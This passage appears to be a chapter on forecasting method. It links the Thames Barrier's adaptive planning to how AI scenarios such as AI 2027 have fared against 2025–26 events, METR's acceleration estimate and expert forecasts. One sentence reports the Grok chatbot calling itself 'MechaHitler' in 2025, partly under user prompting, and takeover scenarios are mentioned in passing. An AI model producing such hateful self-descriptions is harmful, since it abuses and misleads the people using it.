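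London's flood defences are the best-known example. After a storm surge killed about 300 people in eastern England in 1953, the government built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that first protected the city in the early 1980s. The Environment Agency published a successor plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. Its main version allows for a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100. Planners also examined an extreme case, at first a rise of up to 4.2 metres in the highest water levels, which they reduced to 2.7 metres after new climate research. They kept several long-term options open, including improving the present barrier and building a new one further downstream.

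The agency monitors ten indicators, including average sea level, the height of storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It also follows changes in land use and in the number of people at risk.

The clearest limit is about 50 barrier closures a year. Engineers want to stay within it because frequent use leaves less time for maintenance and makes a failure more likely. In the wet winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, 41 of them because of high river flow. The agency did not start building a replacement, since one unusual winter is poor evidence of a lasting change. A rise in the average number of closures caused by higher tides would be much more serious.

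The plan has to trigger decisions long before the defences become inadequate, because a major barrier takes about 30 years to plan and build. A simple formula gives the trigger:

trigger = limit of the defences − (expected yearly rise × years needed to respond)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the defences are adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and it has already risen 20. If it rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 24 centimetres in the 30 years needed for a new barrier. The trigger for deciding to build is therefore 36 centimetres, which the sea would reach in 20 years. If the rate is 12 millimetres a year, the trigger drops to 24 centimetres, and planners must decide in a little over three years. They therefore need to use the rate of rise as a signpost too.

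The agency checks the indicators about every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The first full review found that sea-level rise in the estuary was accelerating. The updated plan of 2023 therefore moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the barrier open on more high tides, which would protect it from overuse. The update also calls for a decision on the long-term option by 2040, so that the option can be in operation by 2070.

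The reviews show that a public body can revise such a plan without waiting for a flood, but not yet that it will act when the most expensive measure is triggered, because the decision about a new barrier is still to come.

### Applying the method to AI

When the danger grows quickly, the same formula requires a decision on much weaker evidence. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress 25 times as fast by August 2027. If a government regards that as the limit and needs 18 months to set up a system of inspections, it would have to decide in February 2026, when the figure is only 1.5, which may be too close to normal for outsiders to measure reliably. If it had already passed the law and trained the inspectors, and needed only two months, it could wait until June 2027, when the figure is 10 and the evidence is much stronger.

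Fast change also has an advantage for observers, because two AI scenarios that disagree about the next year can be compared within months, while World3's runs took half a century to separate. This helps only if the scenarios disagree early and someone outside the AI companies can measure the difference. A set of contrasting AI scenarios for 2030, such as the British government's, would be more useful for warning if it also included, for each pair, the first measurable quantity on which the two should differ and the date by which the gap should exceed the measurement error.

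The limit is also far less certain for AI. Engineers can survey a flood wall and calculate how much water it will hold back, but nobody has measured how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. If a government thinks the limit could be 10 instead of 25, it would have had to begin the example's 18-month response in December 2025, before the story's first acceleration milestone.

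## AI 2027 compared with events, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* gave figures for the first months after its publication, so readers could start checking it almost at once. Its writers have graded it more thoroughly than anyone else. In February 2026 they judged that progress was slower than in the scenario. That November they concluded that AI was speeding up AI research so much that events were five months ahead of the scenario.

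### The method and the first grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a four-step method. Forecasters write a detailed, concrete account of how they think the future will go, then wait. They check whether events are roughly following the account and, if so, estimate how fast events are moving compared with it. Finally, they speed up or slow down their forecast to match.

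The pace multiplier estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. In AI 2027, for example, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, about six months after publication. Dividing two by six gives a multiplier of roughly 0.33. The multiplier would mean little if events had taken a different course altogether.

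The group graded 15 quantitative predictions and estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, though the individual measures behind that figure varied a good deal. It judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

One clear miss in AI 2027 was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models repair faults in real software. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 were also too optimistic about this test. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%.

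The time horizon result depends on the choice of baseline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures time horizon as the length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time. That length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of AI 2027's April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from the runs in which AI surpasses human coders in March 2027. But the graph that the forecasters originally shared contained an error, and the length grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. The corrected curve is probably the better guide to what the forecasters believed, but the original graph was the baseline that readers had in advance.

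OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story, though its valuation lagged behind the story's. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The group guesses that no leading company had used far more computing power to train a model than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it is very unsure because companies disclose so little about training.

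Research uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research on software and algorithms, was far behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old figure for the start of the scenario. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers also took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools.

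The group itself estimated that research uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. A critic therefore objected that the 65% mostly reflected things with little direct bearing on what AI can do in practice, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A member of the project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's figures. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's plot depends on research uplift.

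### How far to trust the 65%

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The plain average of all 15 multipliers is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the details. It argued that the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power produces, and that observers can track capability directly. That reason is sensible, and the choice made the scenario look less accurate than the plain average did. But the scenario had not specified any weights, so the group chose them when it already knew the outcomes.

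Forecasters have an obvious motive to grade themselves generously, but the group published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome, so others can check its calculations. An earlier assessment by an outsider was more favorable than the group's own. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, put events roughly one month behind the story because every prediction for August had more or less come true by the end of September. On that estimate, four months of the story took five months in reality, a multiplier of 0.8. Because the period is so short, a two-week error in dating the events could put the multiplier as low as 0.73 or as high as 0.89. The post also acknowledges that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

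Some of the qualitative grades were easy to earn too. AI 2027 described a company training its model to follow a written specification of how it should behave, which the group admits companies were already doing when it published. Other predictions were riskier. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals were 3 to 9 months behind it, but the group now puts the real gap between the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. The smaller gap makes the danger in the story look somewhat worse, because a company with a smaller lead has less time to stop and investigate a problem. AI 2027 also predicted that deployed models would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24. The group lists a possible counterexample from 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.

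The writers had expected a multiplier below 1. One of them explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the story. The others had later medians, and the post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario. The middle of 2027 is about 27 months after April 2025 and the middle of 2028 is about 39 months after, so events would match Kokotajlo's median if they moved at about 0.7 of the story's pace. A grade of 0.65 was close to that and faster than the other writers expected, so it gave the group little reason to abandon its view of the future.

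### From a pace to a date

In the story, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication at the start of April 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) to 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65) after publication, or from December 2027 to June 2029. The group rounds this to "late-2027 to mid-2029".

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and the group used 75% to calculate a new date. The table repeats the calculation for 75% and for the lowest and highest figures from the February grading.

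| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of weights alone shifts the projected date of superintelligence by almost a year and a half. The projection also depends on the starting point. In the story, Agent-3 surpasses human coders only in March 2027, and stretching that date at 65% gives March 2028 instead of December 2027.

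The calculation also assumes that the multiplier stays constant. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it adjusted its estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI-driven acceleration would have the opposite effect. In the story, this acceleration is modest until the end of 2026 and then dominates, so a multiplier measured in 2025 is a poor guide to later progress.

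Part of the rise between February and August may come from a change in the list of predictions. The group had removed expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the large miss on SWE-bench. This makes sense for estimating the current speed, but it makes the two grades hard to compare. The largest error on the new list was about how much attention the public pays to AI. Kokotajlo's team later wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, and suggested in one reply to readers leaving the category out, since public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster or slower. That is a good reason to have kept it out of the multiplier from the beginning.

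The chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, did well in the August grading. The chapter on mid-2026 did worse. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power, and nothing like this seems to have happened. The leading American companies also had weaker security than OpenBrain has at that point in the scenario.

### The tracker of 53 predictions

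An independent tracker, run by someone who works on AI in business, has followed 53 of AI 2027's predictions since about the time the scenario was published. In April 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its creator counts the first three groups as successes, which makes 27 of 53, or 51%.

The success rate depends heavily on which predictions are counted. It rises to 61% if the untestable predictions are left out, and to 87% if the "emerging" ones are left out too. Emerging predictions don't yet have explicit evidence behind them, so the quarter of the list in that category could still prove right or wrong.

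The creator claims that the risks in AI 2027 are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. He argues that most capability predictions are running late, while those about safety, security and government are on time or early. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. In the scenario, hacking of this kind arrives with Agent-2 in early 2027.

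The tracker's categories don't support such a general claim. If most of the capability predictions were late, more than 4 of the 53 predictions would probably be marked "behind", unless the list contains very few capability predictions or files the late ones under "emerging". Only three predictions are marked as ahead. The ability to find software flaws is also a capability, and it counts as a risk arriving early only because the tracker files it under security. Another of his examples is the relationship between the Defense Department and AI companies, which leaves a grader far more room for interpretation than a test score does. The tracker's grades also aren't wholly independent, since its creator calibrates them against the AI Futures Project's own.

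An observer who stretched the scenario's whole timeline by the February multiplier would have expected Agent-2's hacking ability around December 2027. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, about 20 months earlier. A single average multiplier can hide a dangerous ability that arrives early, so observers should keep separate schedules for the abilities they most want warning of.

### How the forecasts moved

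The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in every 2026 update. Most are for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The last row of the table is for a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would choose this system alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

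| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The grading was only a secondary reason for the April revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) mainly cites faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, cut it to 4.5. Impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The update mentions the 65% pace as a further sign that the milestone could come in 2028.

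In August they added two methods, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, they start from a current speed-up of 2, assume that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and calculate when the speed-up will reach 20. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. All the methods, including the 75% pace, gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person had guessed the inputs to several of the methods.

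The forecasts remained very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group admits that it did not make this assumption clear in its earlier forecasts.

### The reversal of November 2026

Evidence from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed the group's mind. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had staff there for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between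 March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the scores of the company's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

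Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this meant for the scenario. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they placed five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A simple calculation also gives 1.7. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, for a total of 1.72.

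Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Kokotajlo had also made the group's earliest forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, giving even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

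The group projected the new figures forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May 2026. All these dates rest on data from one company. The group published in a hurry because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. It couldn't determine why its earlier model had been so wrong.

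A surprising measurement should change a forecaster's mind, but the surprise is also some reason to doubt the measurement. A 4% probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 24. If METR's evidence was six times as probable with a 1.7-fold AI acceleration as without one, the odds would rise to 1 to 4, or 20%. The evidence would have to be 24 times as probable to make the odds even. The group treated METR's estimate as true when it filtered its model for runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration. That is reasonable only if the estimate is very reliable or there was little reason to trust the August model. The latter is plausible, since the group had been revising the model every few months.

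### Comparing 1.7 with the scenario's 1.9

The scenario has research uplift reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026. That figure covers only progress in software and algorithms, while the figure of 1.7 in November covers all progress in AI capabilities, including progress from larger training runs. The lower November figure therefore doesn't show that events are slightly behind schedule.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI help for researchers can improve algorithms but doesn't directly enlarge training runs. If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, algorithms must therefore be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers must be working faster still, because they also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, and the labour speed-up is the square of the algorithmic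 speed-up. Speeding up algorithms 2 to 3 times therefore requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up is now about 10 times, because the easiest ideas have already been found.

*AI 2027* attributes half of AI progress to algorithms. By a rough conversion, algorithmic progress must then be about 2.4 times as fast (1 + 0.72 ÷ 0.5) for overall progress to be 1.72 times as fast. The table converts other figures in METR's range the same way, taking AI's share as 80% throughout.

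| Overall progress | Part due to AI | Algorithmic progress | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.6 | About mid-2026 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | Around New Year 2027 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 |

On this conversion, METR's main figure puts events about two months ahead of the story, less than the five months that Lifland and colleagues calculated. Part of the difference may be due to the delay while a company trains a new model, since better algorithms don't show up in its scores until then. A measured acceleration may therefore reflect research conditions some months earlier. The group had added this delay to its model in August. The bigger problem is that the range is wide. If the figure for all developers is right, events in November were several months behind the story.

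METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The lead also applies to only one measure, not the whole story. At 75% of the story's pace, events in mid-August 2026 would have matched its account of mid-April 2026. To be five months ahead by November, they would have had to cover about 12 months of the story in three. Research uplift lagged furthest in February and was still well behind the other measures in August. Either it rose extraordinarily fast in the autumn, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

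### Objections to the new estimate

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, took no payment, and described the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also says that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The grounds for the 80% were redacted, as Cotra notes, and the calculation of the 1.7 depends on those grounds.

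The data that METR did publish can be read in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the graph of Anthropic's scores and found that they also fit well with a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. The two readings lead to different forecasts because rapid growth caused by a larger model wouldn't necessarily continue.

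Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests faster growth in computing power for experiments as another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling this computing power relative to its trend would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any further help from AI. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else. If AI caused all of that, algorithmic progress would be about twice as fast, which almost exactly matches the schedule in AI 2027.

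Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. On his assumptions, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep current models instead of an older one, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, and it treated the autumn polls as very loose evidence. The objection therefore weakens METR's estimate less than it weakens Cotra's cross-check, which found that the polls agreed with the calculation.

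Tadepalli argues that METR's findings are no evidence about a later step in the scenario, from an excellent AI researcher to superintelligence, which may depend on data from fields outside AI research. Tom Davidson partly disagrees in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the findings, taken at face value, are strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer. He also considers them moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because they bear on how strongly better AI feeds back into AI research. Tadepalli's objection is stronger for tasks whose results are hard to check, since most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

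Others accepted the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this sort of acceleration all along.

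*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), dated 21 November, reached almost the opposite verdict from the AI Futures Project's. It compared the scenario's task lengths with new data on the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario's did. Naam's data describe messy real work, whereas the February grading used METR's tidier coding tasks, so the ratio isn't a pace multiplier for the same quantity. The gap is still a problem for anyone using time horizon as a substitute for research ability, because a model can be on schedule in coding tests while far behind in real research work.

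That substitute is also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The scenario's next set of figures is for the end of December 2026. By then, in addition to the uplift of 1.9, the scenario has the leading company earning $55 billion a year and worth $2.5 trillion, and the group's April 2025 model predicts a time horizon of about three working weeks. In February the group guessed that even with these results it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

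## AI scenarios compared with other forecasts

Other baselines for AI progress take less work than a scenario. An observer could extend a trend line, survey experts, or run a tournament that scores forecasters' answers to dated questions. The AI Futures Project estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but that figure doesn't show whether one of these other methods would have been more accurate.

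### What 2026 Looks Like, year by year

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. He imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, each building on the one before. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

In the story, companies in 2022 turn text predictors into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. Programmers also begin to combine many model calls into larger systems, much like today's agent frameworks. In 2023, the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within about a year. Collier (2026) reviewed the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and counted the cost and revenue predictions as correct.

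The chapter on 2024 did worse. It describes new factories easing the chip shortage, interest in AI fading and AI-written propaganda spreading widely. But the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably been wrong about propaganda, though he thinks much of it could be hidden. *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the story also puts the American–Chinese battle over chips in 2024, whereas the United States restricted exports in late 2022.

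Kokotajlo predicted that in 2025 developers would get better answers by letting models run longer instead of making them bigger, which describes that year's reasoning models well. He also expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but a strong Diplomacy program arrived three years early. He thought AI would become good at acting independently by training on games, but developers trained their agents on maths, coding and web research instead. In his story, AI assistants finally do useful work in 2026, as they now do, but the internet has also split into four territories with separate censorship and propaganda.

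*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the first three chapters.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader chose which predictions to assess after the events and spent about an hour judging them, mostly by intuition. Another grader could easily reach different verdicts. The evaluation lists the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because some companies did.

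The published chapters also contain little of the danger a warning system would have to detect. In the story's 2024, AI systems make obvious mistakes and don't deceive anyone cleverly. Kokotajlo later said that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He thought many readers who expected slow progress had found the earlier chapters plausible without noticing where they were heading. His record is good evidence that he understood where the technology was going, but much weaker evidence that a takeover will follow.

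### The scorecards for Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It describes a path to AGI by 2027, an American government project to build it, and an intelligence explosion before 2030. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written with a lot of help from an AI model, covers eight of the essay's predictions. It marks three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

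One of the three predictions on track concerns effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about tenfold a year, with more computing power and better algorithms each contributing a factor of about 3.2. A 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle roughly supported that pace, with individual models up to a factor of 3.2 above or below the trend line. That difference equals six months of growth at the predicted pace, so a single model launch is poor evidence that the pace has changed.

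In Aschenbrenner's sketch, AI revenue reaches an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. The June scorecard listed this as well behind schedule, citing Jamie Harris's evaluation from March, whose highest figure was about $60 billion. That assessment was out of date within weeks, because OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If Aschenbrenner meant a single company, the prediction still failed, since Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September.

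Aschenbrenner also expected open models, whose weights anyone can download, to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard marks this as plainly wrong because Chinese open models are only three to six months behind the best closed ones. One reader replied that this gap still gives the leading companies a real advantage, and the scorecard's author conceded that the margin isn't huge. The two are partly arguing about different claims. Open models have clearly not faded, but whether a lead of a few months matters in a race between countries depends on how fast AI is improving. The author committed in advance to reopening the verdict if the gap grows beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

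### Forecasters against 18 months of progress

In October 2026, Todd, who had written an influential case for AGI by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with events since early 2025. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
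|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Tasks an AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
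| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Of his own five formal forecasts, two were much too slow and three are within his stated ranges, although his forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months, a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 1. However, forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

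The leaders' boldest claims have not yet been tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's forecast that AI matching Nobel laureates in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and explains why the writer was sceptical. A leader who is nearly right about the next model can still be wrong by years about a claim that large.

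The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has published results that mostly support Todd. Since he used LEAP data, the institute's separate 2022 tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters, is the better check. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four measures, while experts gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did, but all four outcomes depended on the same rapid progress, so they are weaker evidence than four separate tests would be.

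The experts' advantage is not consistent. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

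Some of the forecasting misses also look more dramatic than they were. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% on a hard coding test by the end of 2030, and that a model reached that score almost immediately. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The model had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

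Other forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited most of its 421 respondents through X and its newsletter. Most were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI fairly soon. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their predictions were too high on one coding test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. An older check, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had been about right overall on 32 milestones. Underestimating progress has been the more common error in recent years, especially for maths, but an observer shouldn't assume that any given forecast is too slow.

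### Trend lines as a rival baseline

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. That result covers 38 questions, including some on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where change is often slow, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI well.

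Forecasters who extend a trend must also choose which rate to use. Todd says that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that many people, himself included, were unsure whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. According to Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading, Cotra and Davidson made a worse error in their models of AI timelines. They assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about a single task.

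Even with the right series, the starting figure matters. Epoch AI reports that many people in the AI Digest's survey expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. Tripling the outdated starting figure they were given, $4.7 billion, yields about $14 billion, slightly worse than their forecast. Tripling the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion yields $19 billion, which is closer than their forecast but still far too low.

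Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A scenario can describe one, but its numbers often come from trend lines anyway. Kokotajlo based his 2021 story on Cotra's projections, but assumed that costs would fall and algorithms would improve somewhat faster. His main addition was the order in which chatbots, longer reasoning and agents would appear, which no graph of computing power showed. A trend line is therefore the natural baseline for pace, while a scenario is more useful for deciding what to measure next.

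### Capabilities, politics and harm

According to the 2025 evaluation, Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up better than his social ones. He tended to underestimate how fast capabilities would advance and overestimate how fast society would change. Similarly, respondents to AI Digest's survey expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But the same respondents underestimated revenue by half, so it is too simple to say that society changes more slowly than technology.

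Technical forecasts do not all err in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Cotra scored ten forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) and found milestones arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Maths was far ahead of her forecasts, while logistics was roughly on track. She knew of no AI that had organised a wedding by itself, and was unsure about a child's birthday party. Performance on exact, checkable problems is therefore a poor guide to when an AI could manage a long plot involving many people, as some disaster scenarios require.

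Forecasts of harm are the hardest to score. The AI Digest's respondents predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. They gave a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised it. They gave a 40% chance of a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category, so nobody could score the forecast. These ratings record what a company thinks its models could do, not what harm they have done. An observer who relies on them also needs a substitute in case the company stops publishing them.

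So far, accuracy about the near future has not been a guide to who is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. A scenario author who has predicted benchmark results very well could still badly overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction.

### The scenarios nobody grades

People grade *What 2026 looks like* because it did well. If 50 people each write a scenario, and each has a 5% chance of looking prophetic by luck, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Readers will remember that scenario, and few will check how the others did.

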